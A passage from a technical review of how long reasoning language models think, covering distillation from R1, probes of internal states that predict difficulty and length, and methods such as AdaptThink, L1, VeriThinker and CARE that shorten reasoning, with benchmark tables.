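| Six distilled models | 0.34 |

Distilled models averaged about as many tokens as R1, but they did not use the extra tokens on the same problems. After Hu and colleagues removed the differences between tasks, the correlation between a distilled model's reasoning lengths and R1's was only 0.32. They conclude that the distilled models copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when long reasoning was needed, and that the match with people comes from reinforcement learning.

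The fall from 0.64 to 0.34 overstates the effect of distillation, because R1 is far larger than its students, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A better comparison is with ordinary models of the same sizes, where the correlation falls from 0.53 to 0.34 (p = 0.011). This comparison is still imperfect, because Hu and colleagues counted only the thinking tokens of the distilled models but the whole output of the ordinary ones, which they prompted to think step by step. They also took a single response to each problem, and Arthur's results show how much averaging over many responses can raise such correlations. If distilled models' response lengths vary more between attempts, their correlation would be lower even if their average lengths followed difficulty just as well.

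The evidence that reinforcement learning creates the match is even weaker. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, reached 0.56, which agrees with Arthur's results for the same two models. R1's post-training also included fine-tuning on example reasoning chains.

Hu and colleagues also propose a "linear inflation law", under which distillation multiplies a model's output length by about 2.44, however complex the problem. This can't be exactly true of individual problems if the correlation also fell. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged, so the distilled models would have stayed at 0.53. The figure of 2.44 also doesn't describe raw length, because the researchers fitted it to tokens divided by accuracy.

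Distillation raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%, so some of the added length was useful. Distilled models also still respond to difficulty in other tests, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did on Hassid and colleagues' competition problems. The reduced match with human times may therefore apply mainly to easy tasks, where copied checking steps can affect length more than small differences in the work each problem needs.

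Hu and Wang later argued that training largely fixes how a model distributes its tokens between problems, because the effort setting barely changed that distribution in the GPT-OSS models. If so, the cause of long chains on numeric questions probably lies in training. But all six distilled models learned from the same teacher, and the comparison doesn't show whether a different mixture of subjects would have changed the result.

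### Varying the share of mathematics

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on data with different proportions of mathematics, then compare how long they reason on easy questions in other subjects. None of the training studies above did this, so they leave the causal claim untested.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of their four question sets, and one version did best after training on nothing harder than school word problems. But all four sets were mathematical, and they compared accuracy rather than length. In another experiment, they trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on additional mathematical text before reinforcement learning. This made the later training more effective, and with GRPO, response length rose along with accuracy. Dr. GRPO largely removed the growth in length, so Liu and colleagues warn against taking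 it as evidence that mathematics teaches a model to reason at length.

An experiment on the share of mathematics would have to hold other causes of length constant. Imitation alone could lengthen the chains if the mathematics examples had longer solutions than the rest, and the bias in GRPO could lengthen them if the model failed more often on mathematics. The most useful comparison might be between copies of the model trained with the same share of mathematics but different numbers of easy numeric questions. Under the learned-cue hypothesis, a copy trained on many easy numeric questions, with some penalty for long answers, should write less about Russia's time zones. Under the computation hypothesis, it should write less only if it had found a shorter way to the answer.

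### Difficulty and length in a model's internal states

In the invented example, a model can match its reasoning length to difficulty only if it can judge difficulty before it starts to reason. Researchers look for such judgements in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it reads. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on one set of questions so that the sum predicts a property such as difficulty, then test the probe on new questions. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

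Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of mathematics and coding problems. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with difficulty for people. Difficulty for language models, estimated from their performance, was considerably harder to predict. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate as the model improved, while the probe for model difficulty became less accurate.

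*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found a similar gap on the same kind of competition problem. Before a model had generated anything, rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.87 for human difficulty, but only between 0.40 and 0.64 for the model's own success rate. If reasoning length depends on this information, a model might write at length on problems that are hard for people but easy for the model. Its reasoning length would then follow human difficulty, but the model would be overthinking relative to its own ability.

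Reasoning length can also be predicted before the reasoning begins. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict it from activations at the marker that opens the chain of thought. They used distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, training the probes on 90% of the MATH problems and testing them on the rest. In one of the distilled models, predicted and actual length had a correlation of 0.84, so the probe accounted for about 71% of the variation (0.84²). Sheng and colleagues infer that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. A more cautious reading is that the activations contain features of the question that predict length, which would not require the model to plan.

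A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the model uses this information. For each difficulty level in MATH, Sheng and colleagues calculated the average activations and subtracted the average for Level 1:

rₖ = (average activations, Level k) − (average activations, Level 1)

The vectors for Levels 2 to 5 pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. They were larger at higher levels. Because the same Level 1 average is subtracted from each, even unrelated levels would have a similarity of about 0.5, which is still far below 0.99.

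The researchers then added or subtracted a small multiple of the average direction from the activations while the model was working. Subtracting it shortened the chains and usually lowered accuracy, without changing the length of the final answer. Adding it lengthened the chains and sometimes raised accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, went from 50.4% to 55.0% on AIME 2024. The direction seems to affect length largely by changing the probability of the marker that ends the chain of thought. These experiments show that changing the activations changes the length, which the correlation alone could not show.

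Subtracting the direction significantly shortened reasoning on MMLU, which covers many subjects, without harming accuracy. The researchers had derived the direction from mathematics problems alone, so some of the same mechanisms evidently control reasoning length in both mathematics and general knowledge. This makes it more plausible that training on mathematics could lengthen reasoning in other subjects, because a change to those shared mechanisms would affect other subjects too. It doesn't show that training makes such a change.

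### Reading difficulty or recognising a subject

A probe that predicts difficulty could be relying on simpler features of the question. Hard competition problems may use more notation than easy ones, or come more often from particular branches of mathematics. A probe that relied on these features would work well on new problems from the same collection, even with no information about the steps they require. As a control, researchers can test how well a question's words alone, or its length alone, predict the same property. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* includes both kinds of control for its predictions of success.

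Sheng and colleagues trained and tested their probe within MATH, where every question is mathematical, so its predictions can't come from distinguishing mathematics from other subjects. For the same reason, this test can't show whether the model would be set to write more on an easy numeric question than on an equally easy history question.

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) goes a little further by testing a probe on a different collection from the one used to train it. Its researchers trained the probe on DeepMath, a set of demanding problems with difficulty ratings, and applied it to GSM8K, a set of school problems. The probe rated the GSM8K problems as easier, so it did not rate all mathematics the same. But DeepMath problems come from Olympiad mathematics, so a probe that had learned to recognise Olympiad wording would also rate GSM8K as easier.

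Evidence from outside mathematics is more limited. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates difficulty on several kinds of task from a model's internal states, without generating an answer, but leaves generalisation to unfamiliar subjects for future work.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* compares six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, using 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). Probes on the activations at the last token of the question did not predict difficulty better in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones. Training in reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make difficulty easier to read at that point, at least with a linear probe. Any difference in how the models adjust their reasoning length would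 have to come from how they use the information.

The study did find a difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones once the models started to reason. The researchers tracked activations from token to token and measured how directly they moved from start to finish, adjusting for length because long chains take less direct paths simply by being long. After this adjustment, the paths of reasoning models on programming problems became more direct as difficulty rose, with a typical rank correlation of 0.41, compared with −0.04 in the ordinary models. In mathematics the figures were 0.05 and −0.11. If reasoning training changed models most in the subject that supposedly dominates it, one would expect the larger contrast in mathematics. But this measure describes how a model's activations change as it works, not how long its reasoning is.

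These results also can't show whether the models respond to subject or to difficulty, because the researchers estimated difficulty separately in each of the three subjects. A programming problem and a mathematics problem with the same difficulty score may not be equally hard.

A fairly simple extension of Sheng and colleagues' experiment could test this. Researchers could apply the probe, which was trained on MATH, to pairs of easy questions that people answer equally quickly from memory, one whose answer is a number and one whose answer is a name. If the probe predicted longer reasoning chains for the questions with numerical answers, and the model did write longer chains for them, the activations that predict length would be responding to the type of answer.

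## What happens when models are trained to reason less

Shortening a model's reasoning can show whether the length was necessary, whereas probes can show what the model's activations contain. If researchers cut reasoning on a class of questions and accuracy holds, the extra length was unnecessary for those questions. If accuracy falls, some of the removed reasoning was probably useful.

The simplest version of this test needs no training. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B an empty chain of thought, so that it answered directly, and compared 16 of these answers to each MATH500 problem with 16 written after the model's usual reasoning. The model was about as accurate without the reasoning on Levels 1 to 3, and slightly more accurate on Level 1. It writes about 1,780 thinking tokens on Level 1 and 2 problems, by the estimate given earlier, and nearly all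 of that seems to be overthinking.

Training complicates the inference because it changes more than length. A model may keep its accuracy only because the training made it better at the questions, or lose accuracy because the training went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that length penalties can make accuracy collapse abruptly, often early in training. A model can also move its working into the visible answer.

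### Four ways to shorten reasoning

AdaptThink teaches a model to choose between a normal chain and an empty one. For each response, the training algorithm uses the advantage

A = δ × S + R − R₀

Here S is 1 if the response skips the chain and 0 otherwise, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R₀ is the original model's average reward on the same question, and the bonus δ is 0.05. If a model is right 98% of the time with a chain and 95% without, skipping earns 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00 on average and thinking earns 0.98, so training favours skipping. If the figures are 80% and 60%, skipping earns 0.65 and thinking earns 0.80, so training favours the chain. Because the original model never skips, the researchers force half of the training responses to start with an empty chain.

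Zhang, Lin and colleagues used only mathematics problems for training, 40,000 in total. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Lengths include the visible answer.

| Test | Chains skipped after training | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.6% | 682 | 309 | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| MATH500 | 76.6% | 3,674 | 1,875 | 90.2% | 92.0% |
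| AIME 2024 | 6.3% | 10,306 | 8,599 | 53.5% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 16.4% | 1,257 | 856 | 63.4% | 63.6% |

Within mathematics, the trained model skips the reasoning chain on nearly all school problems and on hardly any olympiad-level ones. Before training, the model scored 85.1% on GSM8K with an empty chain, 2.8 points less than with a normal one. Training raised its accuracy without a chain by about six points, which more than made up the difference.

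Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used the same set of 40,000 problems to train a model to follow a length given in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." The reward for the first version, L1-Exact, is

r = C − α × |T − n|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the requested length, n is the actual length, and α is 0.0003. If the request is for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.85, and so does one of 500. This reward therefore discourages a model from finishing early. A second version, L1-Max, treats the request as an upper limit:

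r = C × clip(α × (T − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α and a limit of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000.

Aggarwal and Welleck also compared L1 with a control, the same starting model trained similarly but without length requests. L1-Exact was about one point less accurate than the control, and L1-Max matched the control, often with as few as half the tokens of L1-Exact. The length control L1-Exact learned from mathematics carried over only partly to other subjects. It missed the requested length by about 3% on mathematics, but by about 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge.

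*VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shortened reasoning without using a reward. It fine-tuned a model on questions with worked solutions, training it to reply with one of two fixed sentences depending on whether the solution was right. The training data contained no short chains to imitate, yet the model's own chains became shorter. On MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 3,790 tokens to 2,125, and its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%.

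Chains also got shorter when the researchers swapped the two replies or replaced them with "North" and "South", but not when they assigned the replies at random. This suggests that the chains shortened because the model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then cut off 50 correct solutions just before the first "Wait" and measured how likely the model was to write that word next. Training made it much less likely. When they inserted a mistake such as 3 × 7 = 27, the probability rose by about 1% instead. Reasoning chains on MATH500 shrank by 41% on questions the trained model answered correctly and by 8% on those it got wrong, although the second group is presumably harder. Much of the original length apparently came from rechecking correct work, whatever the subject of the question.

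Model merging takes a weighted average of the parameters of a reasoning model and an ordinary model, with no new training. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues merged R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an ordinary mathematics model, accuracy held on GSM8K but fell from 90.2% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 53.5% to 36.9% on AIME 2024. Averaging the parameters probably damaged the model's ability as well as shortening its reasoning. Chains on AIME were only 16% shorter, which hardly explains the loss of almost a third of the correct answers.

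### Results on easy and hard questions

Aggarwal and colleagues used OptimalThinkingBench to test models whose reasoning had been shortened by these methods. They also tested SB-DS, which is apparently a version of ShorterBetter, another method based on reinforcement learning. The token counts are for thinking tokens on the easy questions.

| Model | Tokens, easy | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
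|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 | 91.5% | 23.6% |
| with VeriThinker | 689 (−41%) | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| with SB-DS | 110 (−91%) | 82.2% | 14.5% |
| with L1 | 1,037 (−12%) | 91.1% | 21.8% |
| with AdaptThink | 211 (−82%) | 90.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1% | 47.7% |
| with model merging | 1,024 (−36%) | 97.6% | 46.5% |
| with L1 | 867 (−45%) | 97.5% | 34.6% |

The methods removed between 12% and 91% of the thinking tokens on easy questions. Accuracy on these questions changed by less than one point in five of the six cases, so most of the removed tokens were unnecessary. On the hard questions, accuracy fell in every case except AdaptThink.

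Some of those declines may be due to chance. Half of the hard score comes from only 60 competition problems, so a change of one or two points means little. On the 550 puzzles alone, L1 raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points, while merging lowered Qwen3-8B's by 5.2 points, compared with 1.2 on the full hard score.

The two L1 results show that how much length helps also depends on the model. On hard questions, L1 cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's output by 76% and its accuracy fell 1.8 points, while a 65% cut to Qwen3-8B's output lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fails most of these questions even at full length, so much of its output went into failed attempts. Qwen3-8B solves nearly half of them, and some of the tokens it lost were evidently necessary. L1's output length also depends on the length requested in the prompt, so a different request could have given a different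 trade-off.

### Mathematics and general questions after training

In Aggarwal and colleagues' tables, AdaptThink cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thinking tokens by 82% across the easy half, but by only 37% on the general questions in that half. Because the 82% includes the general questions, the reduction on the other easy questions must have been even larger. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that training for efficient reasoning in mathematics may not generalise to other subjects.

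If the overall figure is a plain average of the two subjects, as the earlier calculations suggested, the mathematics figure after AdaptThink is 2 × 211 − 356 = 66 tokens. The table's mathematics column is inferred this way for every model and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | General questions | Easy mathematics (inferred) | Mathematics ÷ general |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 562 | 1,782 | 3.2 |
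| with VeriThinker | 430 | 948 | 2.2 |
| with SB-DS | 180 | 40 | 0.2 |
| with L1 | 562 | 1,512 | 2.7 |
| with AdaptThink | 356 | 66 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 854 | 2,322 | 2.7 |
| with model merging | 553 | 1,495 | 2.7 |
| with L1 | 560 | 1,174 | 2.1 |

AdaptThink cuts thinking tokens on easy mathematics by 96%. The model goes from writing three times as much on mathematics as on general questions to writing about a fifth as much.

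The reversal does not depend on using the plain average. After AdaptThink, the overall average (211 tokens) is lower than the average for general questions (356), so the average for mathematics must be below 211, however the two are weighted. Only the figure of 66 depends on the weighting. Weighting every question equally would give a mathematics average of about −1,240 tokens, which is impossible and so is further evidence that the overall figure is a plain average.

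The questions and the steps they require were the same before and after training, so required computation cannot explain why mathematics went from having the longer chains to having the shorter ones. The model had changed, having been trained on mathematics problems with a bonus for skipping the chain. This suggests that training sets much of the difference between subjects. It also fits the learned-cue hypothesis, because in this training a mathematical question was no longer a sign that a long chain would earn more reward. Merging, which involves no training on any subject, left Qwen3-8B's ratio at 2.7.

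However, the fact that training can reverse the difference doesn't show that mathematics in the original training created it. There are also two reasons to interpret the reversal cautiously.

One caveat is that these counts include only thinking tokens. When the AdaptThink model skips its chain of thought on mathematics tests, its visible answers contain the working and average 426 tokens. On MMLU, the original model's answers without a chain of thought average 128 tokens. Adding these rough figures to the thinking tokens gives nearly 500 tokens for each subject, so the order may not reverse in total output. But the original gap of more than 1,000 tokens would still disappear.

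SB-DS suggests that the visible working matters. It leaves about 40 thinking tokens on easy mathematics, slightly fewer than AdaptThink, but by the same calculation its accuracy there falls from about 98% to 81%, while AdaptThink's falls only to about 96%. On general questions, SB-DS removes 68% of the tokens and loses 1.5 points. The computation hypothesis would predict this pattern if SB-DS models don't do the missing reasoning in their visible answers, because easy mathematics needs some working and recall needs little. Damage from the training could also explain the loss.

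The other reason for caution is that the general questions are not especially easy for this model. It gets 15% of them wrong, compared with about 2% of the easy mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MMLU falls by 12.2 points without a chain of thought. Reasoning longer on general questions than on easy mathematics could therefore reflect where the model needs more help, in which case the original order was the mistake.

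Comparing the numeric questions with the other general questions could help decide between these readings. If AdaptThink taught the model to skip the chain of thought when a question looks like easy mathematics, its 37% saving on general questions should come mainly from numeric ones. If the model learned to estimate its chance of success, the saving should be similar for names and numbers that it recalls equally well.

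### Routers

A router leaves the model as it is and decides for each question whether to turn thinking on. Aggarwal and colleagues tested an openly available router, a language model that they prompted to classify questions as simple or complex, with four Qwen3 models. They compared it with an ideal router that always uses non-thinking mode for the easy half of the benchmark and thinking mode for the hard half. The combined score is

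F = 2 × E × H ÷ (E + H)

where E is the score on easy questions, with its penalty for thinking tokens, and H is accuracy on hard ones.

| Qwen3 average | Thinking tokens, easy | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 1,544 | 97.0% | 45.9% | 24.3 |
| Never thinking | 0 | 94.5% | 13.7% | 23.7 |
| Trained router | 876 | 95.9% | 41.7% | 46.9 |
| Ideal router | 0 | 94.5% | 45.9% | 61.2 |

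The trained router nearly doubles the combined score but remains about 14 points below the ideal router. It keeps most of the benefit of thinking on hard questions, but it also keeps 57% of the tokens on easy ones, which means it often classifies easy questions as complex. This is a poor result given how little the mazes and logic puzzles resemble the easy questions.

The averages do not show which easy questions the router wrongly sends to thinking mode. Mathematics has the longest chains and makes up half of the average, so sending most easy mathematics problems to thinking mode would alone produce most of the 876 tokens. In that case, the router would be using the same cue that the learned-cue hypothesis attributes to reasoning models.

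The ideal router turns thinking on or off based only on which half of the benchmark a question comes from. On easy questions, it is 1.4 points less accurate than the trained router, which turns thinking on for some questions where it helps. A better router would need to predict how much thinking would help on each question.

### Questions a model can partly solve

*To Think or Not to Think*, from September 2026, examines which math questions show that benefit. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models. They called a question easy if more than 75% of the responses were right, hard if at most 25% were, and partly solvable otherwise. On partly solvable questions, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much shorter or longer. On easy and hard questions, length made little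 difference to accuracy.

Part of this pattern comes from how the groups were defined. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the easy GSM8K questions correctly in all 64 responses, so accuracy on those questions could not vary with length.

The researchers then trained models with a length penalty, r = C − n ÷ N, where N is the maximum length. Qwen3-4B's responses first became shorter without losing accuracy, but later in training they grew again, mainly because wrong responses got longer. The opposite reward, which adds n ÷ N, lengthened the reasoning, but later in training the extra text was increasingly repetition.

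Their own method, CARE, chooses the direction separately for each question. It samples 16 responses, compares the accuracy of the eight shorter ones with that of the eight longer ones, and sets

r = C + d × n ÷ N

with d = −1 if the shorter ones are more accurate, +1 if the longer ones are, and 0 if there is no difference. Averaged over four mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.4%, while its length fell from 11,078 tokens to 6,907.

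Most of that reduction did not need a length term. Training the same model for correctness alone cut its responses to 7,767 tokens and raised accuracy to 54.8%. The researchers limited training responses to 6,144 tokens, which also discourages very long chains. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier argument that reinforcement learning on mathematics can shorten a model's chains when they are already long.

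CARE also does nothing to discourage long chains on numeric questions easy enough that all 16 responses are right, because d is then 0. AdaptThink's bonus does apply to such questions, since skipping reasoning earns an extra 0.05 even when every answer is right.

A reward can also target a particular kind of unnecessary reasoning. For questions with missing information, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of the chain to identify what was missing. They penalised reasoning that continued after a chain had settled whether the question could be answered. This shortened chains by 44% on average and made the models better at declining unanswerable questions, without making them worse at answering the others. The training questions covered mathematics and other topics.

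### Length controls in commercial models

Commercial models are trained to control how long they reason, and customers can also adjust this through options such as OpenAI's effort setting. Changing the setting does not necessarily help if a model reasons too long on some questions and too briefly on others.

The South Korean company Naver adopted L1's method for its own model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers added a token limit to each training prompt (1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384). They trained for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward to teach the model to follow the limit, then for about 100 steps with L1-Max to teach it to stop earlier where possible.

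Even the smallest of these limits is far above what an easy question needs, so the limit alone cannot stop a model from using a few hundred unnecessary tokens to answer with a number it can recall. Any reduction on such questions has to come from the L1-Max stage, which rewards a correct answer more the further its length falls below the limit. Comparing token counts for easy questions in several subjects before and after that stage would show whether the reduction extends beyond mathematics.
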